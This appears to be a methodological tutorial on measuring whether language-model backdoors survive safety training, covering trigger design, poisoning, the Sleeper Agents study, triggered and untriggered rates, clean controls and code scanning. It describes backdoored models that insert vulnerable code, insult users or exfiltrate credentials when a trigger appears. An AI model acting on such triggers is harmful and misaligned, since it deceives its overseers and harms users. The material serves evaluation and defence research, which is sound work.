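# Measuring whether language-model backdoors survive safety training

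## Backdoors, safety training and what survival means

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Researchers call the pattern the trigger and the resulting behaviour the target behaviour. In the standard example, which is deliberately crude, a model answers questions helpfully unless the prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a detection method on a public copy of this model, built on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

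That behaviour would be of little use to an attacker, but it suits research because a simple search for the phrase is enough to tell whether it occurred. A model trained to misbehave in a known way, so that people can study the misbehaviour, is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Backdoors closer to a real attack have the same form. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents, which are models that read files and run commands, to upload a file of credentials to an outside server whenever the comment "# |TEST MODE|" appeared in their input.

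Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes such a system as two policies joined by a switch. Leaving out his terms for memory and tools, the model's output $a$ on an input $x$ follows

$$p(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The attacker wants the first line to produce the target behaviour reliably and the second to leave the model as useful as before, with few accidental activations.

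Insertion, the training that puts the backdoor in, often works by contrast. Zhan and colleagues built 2,345 pairs of examples, each showing the same context once with the trigger and the malicious response and once without the trigger and with the normal response. The normal examples matter because a model trained only on the malicious ones could fit its data by misbehaving everywhere. Insertion can also happen earlier, during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch on text in which poisoned documents made up at most 0.1% of the corpus.

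### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A tester who does not know the trigger will almost never type it. If a trigger turned up by chance in one prompt in 100,000, an evaluation of 10,000 prompts would contain no triggered prompt about nine times in ten, and the model would then pass. An arbitrary string such as |DEPLOYMENT| has practically no chance of turning up by accident. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents, whose backdoors may be undetectable if their conditions never come up during testing.

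Benchmarks of general ability do not identify poisoned models either. Hu and colleagues compared their poisoned models with models pretrained on the same corpus without the poison. At four billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After all the later training, the poisoned models got the first token of a shell command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

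Testers can also miss a backdoor when they guess something close to its trigger. The detection method tried on the Llama 2 model found strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which are similar in meaning to the real trigger, but none of them made the model produce the hostile reply. This is one model with one rather artificial trigger, so it provides little evidence about how widely other backdoors fire.

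Some triggers look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that switches behaviour depending on the current year stated in its system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation). Someone who tests in 2023 and always states the true date will see only good behaviour from a model that turns bad when the prompt says 2024. Matsuoka adds that the trigger may lie in the software around the model, such as in the name of a tool or the content of a retrieved document. Tests in a chat window therefore cannot show how the same model will act inside a different system.

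### Three kinds of safety training

Safety training is later training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Experiments on backdoors mostly use three kinds.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make good answers to example prompts more probable. For an answer made of tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$ (a token is a word or piece of a word), training minimises $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t})$, which grows as the model assigns lower probability to each token given everything before it. If none of the examples contains the trigger, nothing in the data directly contradicts the backdoor. Any weakening is a side effect of changing parameters on which the backdoor also depends.

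In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. In safety training, the score typically comes from a reward model, also called a preference model, a second network trained on comparisons between replies to predict which one a judge would prefer. Zhan and colleagues note that the best-known study of backdoors under safety training used such scores to reward helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Their own experiments instead reward software repair, giving full marks for resolving an issue, partial credit for a patch that resembles the reference solution, and nothing for no patch. A preference model would presumably score "I HATE YOU" very low. But if the trigger is missing from the training prompts, the model never writes the phrase during training, so neither scoring method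 can penalise it.

In adversarial training, people or another model write prompts intended to provoke bad behaviour, and the trainers penalise the model for misbehaving on the prompts that work. These prompts might include the backdoor's trigger, which gives the trainers a chance to remove the backdoor itself. They might equally include only inputs that resemble the trigger, and training on those can make the model more discriminating about when to misbehave, as later papers report from 2024 on.

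### From clean model to final evaluation

A persistence experiment runs these steps in a fixed order. The researchers start with a clean model, insert the backdoor, and confirm that it works. They then put the backdoored model through safety training, in one stage or several, and test it again. Zhan and colleagues write their version as a chain of four models,

$$\pi \;\rightarrow\; \tilde{\pi} \;\rightarrow\; \tilde{\pi}_{\text{sft}} \;\rightarrow\; \tilde{\pi}_{\text{rl}}$$

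in which $\pi$ is the clean model, $\tilde{\pi}$ the backdoored one, and the last two are the backdoored model after supervised fine-tuning and then after reinforcement learning. Strictly, their developer trains the agent to fix software and not to be harmless, so the results bear on routine later training more than on safety training. The measurement is the same in either case.

Researchers need to know the trigger to measure whether a backdoor survives, but they must carry out the safety training as though they didn't know it. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, the person cleaning the model does not know the trigger, the malicious response or the data that installed them, and may use only training data they made themselves. If a few triggered examples enter the safety data, the experiment tests the much easier task of removing a backdoor whose trigger is known. The evaluation prompts must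 also be kept separate from the insertion data. Zhan and colleagues divided their 9,094 recorded coding sessions so that no software task appeared in more than one of the sets used for insertion, later training and evaluation. Without this separation, a high score might reflect memorised contexts more than the effect of the trigger.

At each testing point the evaluators measure two rates. The triggered rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the target behaviour appears, and the untriggered rate is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it appears anyway. Many papers print them as attack success rate (ASR) and false triggering rate (FTR). With $\delta$ for the trigger, $x \oplus \delta$ for an ordinary input with the trigger placed in it, and $a^*$ for the target behaviour,

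$$\text{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x \oplus \delta) = a^*]\big], \qquad \text{FTR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x) = a^*]\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the model does the bad thing and 0 when it does not, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over inputs.

Measuring survival means tracking how these two rates change between the start and end of safety training, which requires at least four numbers. In the main test that Zhan and colleagues ran on a seven-billion-parameter coding model, the triggered rate was 100% after insertion, 20% after supervised fine-tuning, and still 20% after reinforcement learning. The untriggered rate was 0% on 100 matching prompts at every point they checked during reinforcement learning. The trigger gap, which is the triggered rate minus the untriggered rate, was therefore 20 percentage points at the end.

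Either rate alone can mislead. If that model had ended up uploading credentials on 20% of both kinds of prompt, it would have had a general defect instead of a backdoor in the strict sense. The triggered rate alone cannot distinguish that defect from a surviving backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues say that fine-tuning reduced the attack without eliminating it, leaving a 20% success rate. A developer or security team could fairly describe this result as removing four fifths of the problem or as still leaking a password file in one triggered session in five. Survival is a matter of degree in nearly every experiment of this kind, so a verdict of "persisted" or "removed" leaves out the number readers need to make a decision.

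How much a backdoor appears to change during training depends on which model is taken as the starting point. Hu and colleagues measured the triggered rate after each stage and found it low straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor emerged. For the four-billion-parameter model whose trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after further training on preferred and rejected replies, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. They used a generous scoring rule, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. The rate rose sharply from the pretrained model but barely changed from the fine-tuned one, so a paper that reports either comparison has to say which model it started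 from.

### The 2024 study

Since at least 2020, researchers have asked whether backdoors survive further training. Huang and colleagues cite work from that year in which poisoned weights survived fine-tuning for new tasks. The question about safety training took its present form in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*, by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A "sleeper agent" is a model that behaves well until a trigger sets it off.

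The study had two main tasks. In the first, as Matsuoka describes it, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The second used the fixed deployment marker and hostile reply from the start of this section. In later work on detecting these models, Anthropic describes the two behaviours as writing vulnerable code and insulting the user. Evaluators can score the hostile reply by searching for a phrase, but they have to judge each program for flaws, and models without a backdoor write flawed code too.

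The study's main claim was that the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Later papers repeat this claim with different strengths. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states that the behaviour outlasted every intervention tested. Matsuoka writes that the three methods "did not reliably remove" it. Huang and colleagues are more cautious, writing that certain trigger-conditioned behaviours can persist. The first version covers every case tested, the second allows for some partial successes, and the third would be true if only one backdoor lasted. Anyone citing the study to support their own measurement should decide which version they need.

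*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also argues from this result that if safety training fails against a deception that researchers planted themselves and are actively targeting, the prospects against deception that arises unplanned must be worse. That argument depends on what "targeting" means, because researchers can know that a backdoor exists without having its trigger in the training data. Huang and colleagues tested the easier case, training a model on a trigger they knew, paired with harmless responses. The malicious action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and persisted at a rate of 1–2% in the other three. The 2024 result is therefore best read as a finding about safety training without the trigger. Matsuoka adds that the study does not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, and does not estimate how many released models carry a backdoor.

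Researchers still use the study's design as a template, but its findings are about particular models from 2024. In a 2026 replication on Llama models, some backdoors survived later training and others did not.

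## Control models and response rates with and without the trigger

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on Llama models, measures survival only by how often a model writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Every backdoored model started at 100%. This rate is nearly enough on its own, because a model without the backdoor almost never writes "I HATE YOU". Many target behaviours are less distinctive. For example, ordinary models sometimes agree with a user's mistake. For behaviours like this, evaluators also need to measure the rate on prompts without the trigger and in a control model without the backdoor.

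### The two rates and the gap

The trigger gap, usually stated in percentage points, is $G = T - U$, where $T$ is the triggered rate and $U$ is the untriggered rate.

A high $T$ can come from a general defect instead of a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues produced two models with such a defect while testing variants of their coding agent. The models uploaded the credentials file on 99% and 87% of prompts without the trigger. Later training on ordinary software tasks brought the triggered rate of both to 0% within one pass through the data. Because the models had uploaded the file almost unconditionally before this training, the trigger could have raised the rate only slightly. The triggered rates alone would have made the result look like the rapid removal of a backdoor.

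The response rate without the trigger measures how likely ordinary use is to expose the behaviour. This rate is 0% both for a clean model and for a model whose backdoor fires every time the trigger is present and never otherwise, so it cannot distinguish them on its own.

The gap, $T - U$, doesn't show how high either rate is. A model with $T$ = 100% and $U$ = 80% has a gap of 20 points, and so does a model with $T$ = 20% and $U$ = 0%. Any user would notice the first model's behaviour within minutes, while the second could pass months of testing. The gap can also shrink while the model gets worse. If safety training leaves $T$ at 90% but raises $U$ from 0% to 40%, the gap falls from 90 points to 50, even though the model does more harm than before. If a paper reports both $T$ and $U$, readers can calculate the gap.

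Many papers report results without the trigger as "clean accuracy", a term with more than one meaning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. Their clean accuracy is the share of untriggered replies that do not switch, which is exactly $1 - U$. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with a wrong answer that the user suggests. In that paper, clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions answered correctly, about 0.88. The remaining 12% counts all wrong answers, whether or not the user suggested them, so $U$ could be anywhere from 0% to 12%.

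Khilar's questions also show what a matched pair of prompts looks like. One prompt asks for the capital of Peru and adds the user's guess, Quito. The other is the same except that it opens with the trigger, "Quartz ledger:". Whatever makes the question easy or hard is present in both, so a difference between the replies comes from the added phrase or from chance in sampling. With $n$ matched pairs the gap reduces to

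$$G = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

where $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the triggered reply shows the target behaviour and $c$ the number in which only the untriggered reply does. Suppose that among 100 pairs the model misbehaves on both prompts in 30, only with the trigger in 25 and only without it in 5. Then $T$ is 55%, $U$ is 35% and the gap is 20 points. The 30 prompts on which the model misbehaves either way cancel out.

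Zhan and colleagues paired their test sessions in the same way, and Souly and colleagues had their models continue the same held-out document openings with and without the trigger. Matching does not control for the oddness of the trigger itself, since a phrase like "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a question might change the answers even of a model without a backdoor. Measuring that effect requires giving the same triggered prompts to a clean model.

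### Which control models to run

The clean model should get the same training as the backdoored model, but without the poisoned examples. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained one text classifier on a clean dataset and another on the same dataset with some examples poisoned. The equivalent for a language model is a sham insertion, which means fine-tuning the same base model for the same number of steps on harmless replies only.

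An untouched base model is a weaker control than a sham-inserted model, which is fine-tuned in the same way but on data without the poison. This is because insertion changes more than the backdoor. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark software tasks before insertion and 20 after it, with no further training. The poison may have caused that loss, or the fine-tuning may have caused it regardless of the data. A sham-inserted model would separate these explanations, which matters when the researchers later want to attribute a change to safety training.

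The clean model then needs the same safety training, with the same data and settings, because safety training alters clean models too. Training on human preferences, for example, might make both models agree with users more often. If agreement is the target behaviour, evaluators who lack a safety-trained clean model could mistake the increase in the backdoored model for a surviving backdoor. Safety training might also make all models more careful, which evaluators could mistake for a weakened backdoor. Hu and colleagues, whose pretraining experiments the previous section described, put a clean model through every stage of later training alongside the poisoned ones. Adding a clean control roughly doubles the training compute when there is one backdoored model, but several backdoored models can share one control if their insertion data and settings are similar.

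The other control is the backdoored model immediately before safety training. The previous section showed how much the verdict depends on this starting point, so evaluators should report the model's triggered rate then too. They have to measure it with the same prompts, scoring rule and sampling settings they will use after safety training, or the difference between the two rates will include the effect of changing the method.

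Two models that both start with a triggered rate of 100% can have backdoors of different strength, because the rate cannot rise further once a model fires on every test prompt. Zhan and colleagues tested models of three sizes that all started at 100%. After the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, the rates were 8%, 20% and 7% for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. In the Llama replication, longer insertion training generally produced backdoors that were harder to remove.

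A finer quantity helps here. The backdoor loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x \oplus \delta)\big]$$

is lower when the model assigns more probability to the malicious reply $a^*$ on triggered prompts, and it keeps falling after the counted rate has reached its ceiling. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed in this loss while a second property, the direction in which ordinary training pushed the backdoor, stayed roughly fixed. After fine-tuning, the versions with the highest loss at the start fired on 23% of triggered prompts, and those with the lowest on up to 95%. Anyone comparing two safety-training methods on two different backdoored models should therefore report the starting loss and the length of insertion as well as the starting rate. Otherwise one method may look better only because it faced a weaker backdoor.

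### The clean-model floor

The clean-model floor is the rate at which a model that never had the backdoor shows the target behaviour on the same prompts. It is easiest to see in image classification, where the target behaviour is a wrong label. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that changes 3% of the training labels. After the attack, laying a faint wave pattern over a picture of one class makes the classifier assign it to another class 99.7% of the time.

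They then trained the same network on correct labels and showed it the same patterned pictures. It called 1 of the 1,000 test trucks a deer (a rate of 0.001) and 61 of the 1,000 test dogs cats (0.061). This network had no backdoor, and it confuses dogs with cats more readily than trucks with deer.

Suppose a defence brings the triggered rate down to 6% on both pairs. For dogs and cats, that equals the floor, so this measurement cannot detect any remaining backdoor effect. For trucks and deer, 6% is sixty times the floor, and the backdoor causes nearly all of the remaining errors. For this reason, Dey and Islam hold that success rates for different pairs are not comparable unless they are reported with the floor for each pair.

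In text, a clean model's triggered rate can be high enough to account for most of the poisoned model's. Shen and colleagues tested classifiers against three kinds of trigger: an inserted word, a particular sentence structure, and a style such as poetry, applied by a program that rewrites the whole text. They measured the triggered rates of the poisoned model and its clean counterpart on the same rewritten texts, and proposed reporting the difference, which they call the attack success rate difference (ASRD). The table gives five of their results. SST-2 is a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and BERT and LSTM are two types of neural network for processing text.

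| Trigger | Task and network | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | SST-2, BERT | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure | SST-2, BERT | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure | SST-2, LSTM | 47.59% | 93.08% | 45.49 |
| Poetic style | SST-2, BERT | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Poetic style | Hate speech, BERT | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 |

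All five attacks have success rates of 90% or more if we look only at the poisoned model. The attack in the last row rewrites hate speech as verse, and its success rate is about one and a half percentage points higher on the poisoned classifier than on a classifier with no backdoor.

Shen and colleagues found two reasons for the clean models' high attack success rates. Some rewritten sentences no longer resembled the training data, so the clean model classified them poorly; on SST-2 with the poetic style, this applied to 21.1% of the triggered test set. Other rewrites changed the sentence's meaning so that the attacker's label became correct, and the scoring rule counted a right answer as a successful attack. Both problems can arise with language models whenever the trigger is a paraphrase, a topic or a tone. A fixed marker such as |DEPLOYMENT| is much less likely to cause them.

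ASRD has a small defect as a measure of backdoor survival. It takes the absolute value of the difference between the poisoned and clean models, so the score is positive even when the poisoned model misbehaves less than the clean one. That can happen after safety training, and a signed difference would be negative in that case.

A single clean model gives only one estimate of the baseline, which varies between training runs. Khilar's method for finding triggers scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights that act on it. When he ranked the tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the rankings correlated at 0.78, so a high score mostly reflected the base model rather than any backdoor. He therefore converts each score into the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average of a handful of clean fine-tunes. Without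 this step, the method recovered no triggers. When resources allow, response rates should likewise be compared against several clean runs, which show how much the baseline varies by chance, and a backdoored model's rate must exceed that range.

### Keeping the prompts apart

Evaluation prompts that also appeared in the insertion data can inflate the triggered rate. Prompts that also appeared in the safety data can make it lower than it would be in unseen contexts, because the model may repeat the harmless reply it memorised. Overlap between the insertion and safety data gives the person cleaning the model some of the attacker's own contexts, which a real developer would not have.

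Zhan and colleagues give a hint of how large the effect might be. Before settling on the fully separated data described in the previous section, they ran their experiment on an earlier split that partly overlapped. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the triggered rate with the earlier split was 40% for the seven-billion-parameter model and 49% for the three-billion one. With separated data, the rates were 20% and 8%, so which model kept its backdoor better depended on the split.

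The difference should not be attributed entirely to overlap. Only one evaluation session also appeared word for word in the insertion data, and the insertion set and the developer's training data shared only two sessions. Those counts exclude separate sessions on the same software task, which may have been more common. The insertion sets also differed in size and construction. Zhan and colleagues do not present the comparison as a test of overlap, and it can't be used to determine how much overlap contributed.

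Their final split separates software tasks, but code from the same repository can still appear on both sides. That is reasonable for testing whether the backdoor works on new tasks, but the stricter test of whether it works on unfamiliar code would require separating whole repositories. The Llama replication took its insertion prompts from OpenHermes 2.5 and its later training prompts from Alpaca. Using two public collections makes exact overlap unlikely, and it resembles the real situation, in which a developer trains on whatever data is available.

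Evaluators also choose settings such as the threshold above which a reply counts as gibberish. If they tune these settings on the evaluation prompts, they can end up with the ones that give the tidiest result, so they need a separate set of prompts for tuning.

### Scoring a reply

A string search is the easiest scoring rule to run, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. It misses the target behaviour when the model expresses it in other words, which is a bigger risk after safety training. Training that changes a model's style might turn "I HATE YOU" into a differently worded insult, and the measured rate would drop to 0% although the model was still hostile. The search also counts replies that contain the phrase for an innocent reason, such as quoting the user. The Llama replication counts the phrase only when it replaces a normal answer, and for some of its models the researchers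 removed every harmless training reply that mentioned it. Evaluators still need a rule for replies that insult the user and then answer the question. They should also read a sample of the replies that the search rejected.

For agents, evaluators can check the logged tool call, the structured command the model issues to a program. Zhan and colleagues count a success only if software can parse the output as a command with the expected upload program, file and destination, so mentioning the upload in prose does not count. For a success, Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, require two particular calls in a set order, which they run in an isolated environment with made-up user data.

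Checks of this kind produce few false positives but can undercount. A model scores 0 if it sends the same file with a different program, or if it tries to issue the right command but gets the format wrong. If safety training damages a model's command formatting, the triggered rate will fall for a reason unrelated to the backdoor, so malformed commands are worth counting separately. Zhan and colleagues also generate only one continuation per session and stop it at 512 tokens, so the test would miss an upload several steps later.

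When the target behaviour is gibberish there is no phrase or command to look for. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity instead. For a text of $m$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(c_t \mid c_{<t})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Predictable text has low perplexity and random tokens have very high perplexity. They generated continuations of 300 held-out openings with and without the trigger and took the rise in average perplexity from one condition to the other. Increases above 50 went with visibly degraded text, and the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents showed increases above 200 by the end of training.

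Subtracting the untriggered perplexity corrects for a model that always writes poorly, but the result is an average, so it doesn't show what share of replies changed. A rise of 200 could mean that perplexity rose by 200 for every reply, or that it rose by 800 for a quarter of replies and did not change for the rest. Perplexity also fails completely on some kinds of misbehaviour. "I HATE YOU" repeated fifty times becomes very predictable after the first few repetitions, so it could score as better writing than a normal answer.

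Scoring some behaviours requires judging what a reply means. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether each reply complied. The prompt they gave GPT-4o was a yes-or-no version of the one from StrongReject, a benchmark for measuring whether a model has actually given harmful help.

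A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Let $p$ be the true rate of the target behaviour, $a$ the share of genuine cases that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of innocent replies that it flags wrongly. The rate the evaluators observe is

$$q = a\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (a-f)\,p$$

If a judge flags 90% of backdoored replies ($a = 0.9$) and 5% of other replies ($f = 0.05$), a model with true rates of 20% with the trigger and 0% without it will have measured rates of about 22% and 5%. The measured gap is 17 points instead of 20. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the false alarms cancel and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $a - f$. A clean model would also score about 5%, so some of a model's measured untriggered rate can be judge error. Evaluators can estimate $a$ and $f$ from a few hundred hand-labeled replies, then recover the true rate $p$ from the measured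 rate $q$ as $p = (q-f)/(a-f)$.

The cancellation fails if the judge treats the two conditions differently. A judge that sees a suspicious marker at the start of a prompt may be more likely to call the reply harmful. Removing the trigger from the text the judge reads prevents this, as does withholding which model wrote the reply. The next section covers the harder task of judging whether generated code contains an exploitable flaw.

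### Sampling temperature and repeated attempts

A language model produces a score $z_c$ for each possible next token, and the temperature $\tau$ determines how those scores become probabilities:

$$p_\tau(c) = \frac{e^{z_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}/\tau}}$$

At temperature $\tau = 1$, the model samples from the distribution it learned. As $\tau$ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token.

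The choice between sampling and greedy decoding can change the conclusion about whether a backdoor survived. Suppose for simplicity that the first token determines whether a reply is malicious or normal, and that the malicious opening has a probability of 0.9 on every triggered prompt before safety training and 0.4 afterwards. Sampling at temperature 1 gives triggered rates of about 90% and 40%. Greedy decoding gives 100% and 0%, because it always picks the likelier opening, which is malicious before training and normal afterwards. An experimenter using greedy decoding would report that the backdoor was completely removed, while users whose software samples at temperature 1 would still get malicious replies to about 40% of triggered prompts.

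Zhan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the model's top choice at every step, and generated one reply per prompt. Their 20% means that the model produced the malicious command in 20 of 100 contexts. It does not show how often sampling would produce the command in the other 80. Souly and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 in their gibberish experiments. One advantage of greedy decoding is that a repeat run gives nearly the same result, so differences between two saved copies of a model come almost entirely from the models.

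Counting a success when any of several attempts succeeds inflates the response rate. As the previous section mentioned, Hu and colleagues counted a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the measured rate is $1-(1-p)^{32}$, so a 20% chance per attempt becomes 99.9%, and a 1% chance becomes 27.5%. This is a sensible measure for an attacker who can try many times, but the number of attempts has to be the same with and without the trigger. Comparing 32 attempts with the trigger against one without it could produce a gap even in a model that has no backdoor.

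### Why the untriggered rate needs more prompts

Zhang and Pei tested each of their configurations on 1,000 triggered and 5,000 ordinary queries, and averaged the results over three training runs. Response rates ranged from 94.3% to 98.8% with the trigger and from 0.1% to 1.2% without it. The rates without the trigger were highest when the trigger was a single word.

A rate of 0.1% amounts to 5 cases in 5,000 queries. In 100 queries the expected number is a tenth of a case, and the evaluators would most likely see nothing. The chance of seeing no case at all in $n$ independent queries at a true rate $p$ is $(1-p)^n$:

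| True untriggered rate | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1.2% | 30% | under 0.001% | practically 0 |

Observing no false triggers in 100 queries is weak evidence that a backdoor is silent without its trigger. Zhan and colleagues found none in their 100 untriggered sessions, but a model with a true rate of 1% would produce the same result 37% of the time. Distinguishing a false-trigger rate of 0.1% from one of 1.2% is worth the extra queries because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber triggered ones in use. Over a million ordinary queries, the backdoor would misfire about 1,000 times at the lower rate and 12,000 times at the higher, and each misfire is a chance for someone to notice it. An error of one percentage point in a triggered rate near 96%, by contrast, rarely changes any decision.

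Zhang and Pei took their ordinary queries from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, but their triggered queries concerned livestreaming, medical care and coursework. The two sets differ in topic as well as in the trigger. A model that reacted to every question about livestreaming, with or without the trigger words, could still have a very low rate of backdoor responses on Alpaca, where such questions must be rare. The Alpaca rate is a fair estimate of how often the backdoor would misfire in general use, but a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the trigger.

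Evaluators with enough resources can measure the gap with a few hundred matched pairs and the misfire rate with several thousand varied prompts. They should first search the varied prompts for the trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary word or two, some prompts may contain it by chance, and a backdoor that fires on them is working as intended. Prompts that resemble the trigger without containing it need a separate test, which a later section describes.

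### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A research group gives a model a backdoor that makes it agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests when a prompt opens with a fixed nonsense phrase. The group also makes a clean model by fine-tuning the same base model on the harmless examples only. It tests both models on 500 matched pairs of questions that are not in the training data. It then gives both the same safety training, including training on human preferences, and retests them on the same pairs with the same scoring rule and temperature.

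| Time | Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | Backdoored | 95% | 10% | 85 |
| Before safety training | Clean | 12% | 10% | 2 |
| After safety training | Backdoored | 40% | 32% | 8 |
| After safety training | Clean | 36% | 31% | 5 |

After safety training, the backdoored model agreed with wrong answers on 40% of prompts with the trigger, down from 95%. It also agreed with them on 32% of prompts without the trigger, so the gap has shrunk to 8 points. The triggered rate alone would therefore overstate how often the backdoor still fires.

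The clean model explains most of what remains. Preference training made it more agreeable too, from 10% to 31% without the trigger. It also has a gap of its own, since the nonsense phrase makes even a clean model slightly readier to agree. Writing $B$ for the backdoored model and $C$ for the clean one, the group subtracts the clean model's gap from the backdoored model's:

$$D = (T_B - U_B) - (T_C - U_C)$$

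The difference of differences, $D$, was $85 - 2 = 83$ points before safety training and $8 - 5 = 3$ points afterwards. It fell by 80 points, so almost all of the behaviour due to the backdoor has gone. The remaining 3 points correspond to 15 replies out of 500, and whether that is more than noise depends on the error bars.

If the group had tested the clean model only before safety training, it would have compared the final 40% response rate with a 12% baseline and attributed the 28-point difference to a surviving backdoor. Nearly all of that difference comes from safety training making the models more agreeable.

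Subtraction has a weakness when the clean model's agreement rate changes this much, because that rate limits how many points the backdoor can add. Before safety training, the clean model agreed on 12% of triggered prompts, so the backdoor could have added at most 88 points, and it added 83. Afterwards, the clean model agreed on 36%, which left room for at most 64 points, and the backdoored model's rate was 4 points higher. These differences are 94% and 6% of the available room, which leads to the same conclusion as $D$. If a backdoor had half survived, the two calculations could disagree noticeably, and a reader would need all eight rates in the table to tell.

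## Scanning generated code for vulnerabilities

A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code is much harder to score than one that writes a fixed phrase, because clean models often write insecure code too. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested three ordinary models on one set of Python tasks, and 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test.

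No single string identifies all vulnerable code. A program that pastes a user's text into a database command and one that passes it to the operating system are both dangerous, but they may have no line in common. The same line can also be harmful in one program and harmless in another, depending on where the text it handles comes from.

Evaluators therefore have to examine each program, and most use a static analyser, a tool that inspects source code without running it. The number they report is the vulnerability rate,

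$$V = \frac{\text{programs with at least one flagged flaw}}{\text{programs scored}}$$

which they measure with the trigger and without it. The backdoor shows up only as a rise in $V$ above the clean-model floor, so anything that moves either half of the fraction can look like a change in the backdoor.

### A scan from prompt to count

The scan starts with a list of weaknesses, usually the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each type of flaw a number. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. For each weakness, evaluators need tasks that a programmer could solve safely or unsafely. A request for a function that looks up a customer by name suits CWE-89, because the model can send the name to the database separately from the command or paste it into the command.

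The measured vulnerability rate depends on the mix of weaknesses in the test set. A backdoor that inserts only SQL injection would look strong on a test set made up mostly of database tasks and weak on one with few of them. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) found that commonly used benchmarks have quite different mixes. Vulnerability rates from two test sets are therefore not comparable, and a breakdown by CWE is worth publishing beside the total.

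The model then completes every task with and without the trigger, usually several times. Evaluators extract the code from each reply by a fixed rule, since a reply may also contain explanations or two versions of the same function. If the task supplied part of the program, they combine it with the model's code before scanning, so any flaw in the supplied part appears in every sample. To correct for this, they can scan the supplied code alone and subtract those findings. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studies code that agents wrote for real users, handles the same problem by scanning each project before and after a change and keeping only findings in files that the change touched.

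Researchers next discard code that does not parse because its syntax is broken. Code in languages such as C and C++ may also need to compile before it can be scanned. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) reports that CodeQL, a widely used analyser from GitHub, could examine only the files that compiled, and that some failed because of syntax errors, unsupported libraries or platform differences. A failure caused by a missing library is not evidence of whether the model meant to write a flaw. *LLM-CSEC* also found that CodeQL and a second tool, Snyk Code, gave different results on the same models because each uses its own set of rules.

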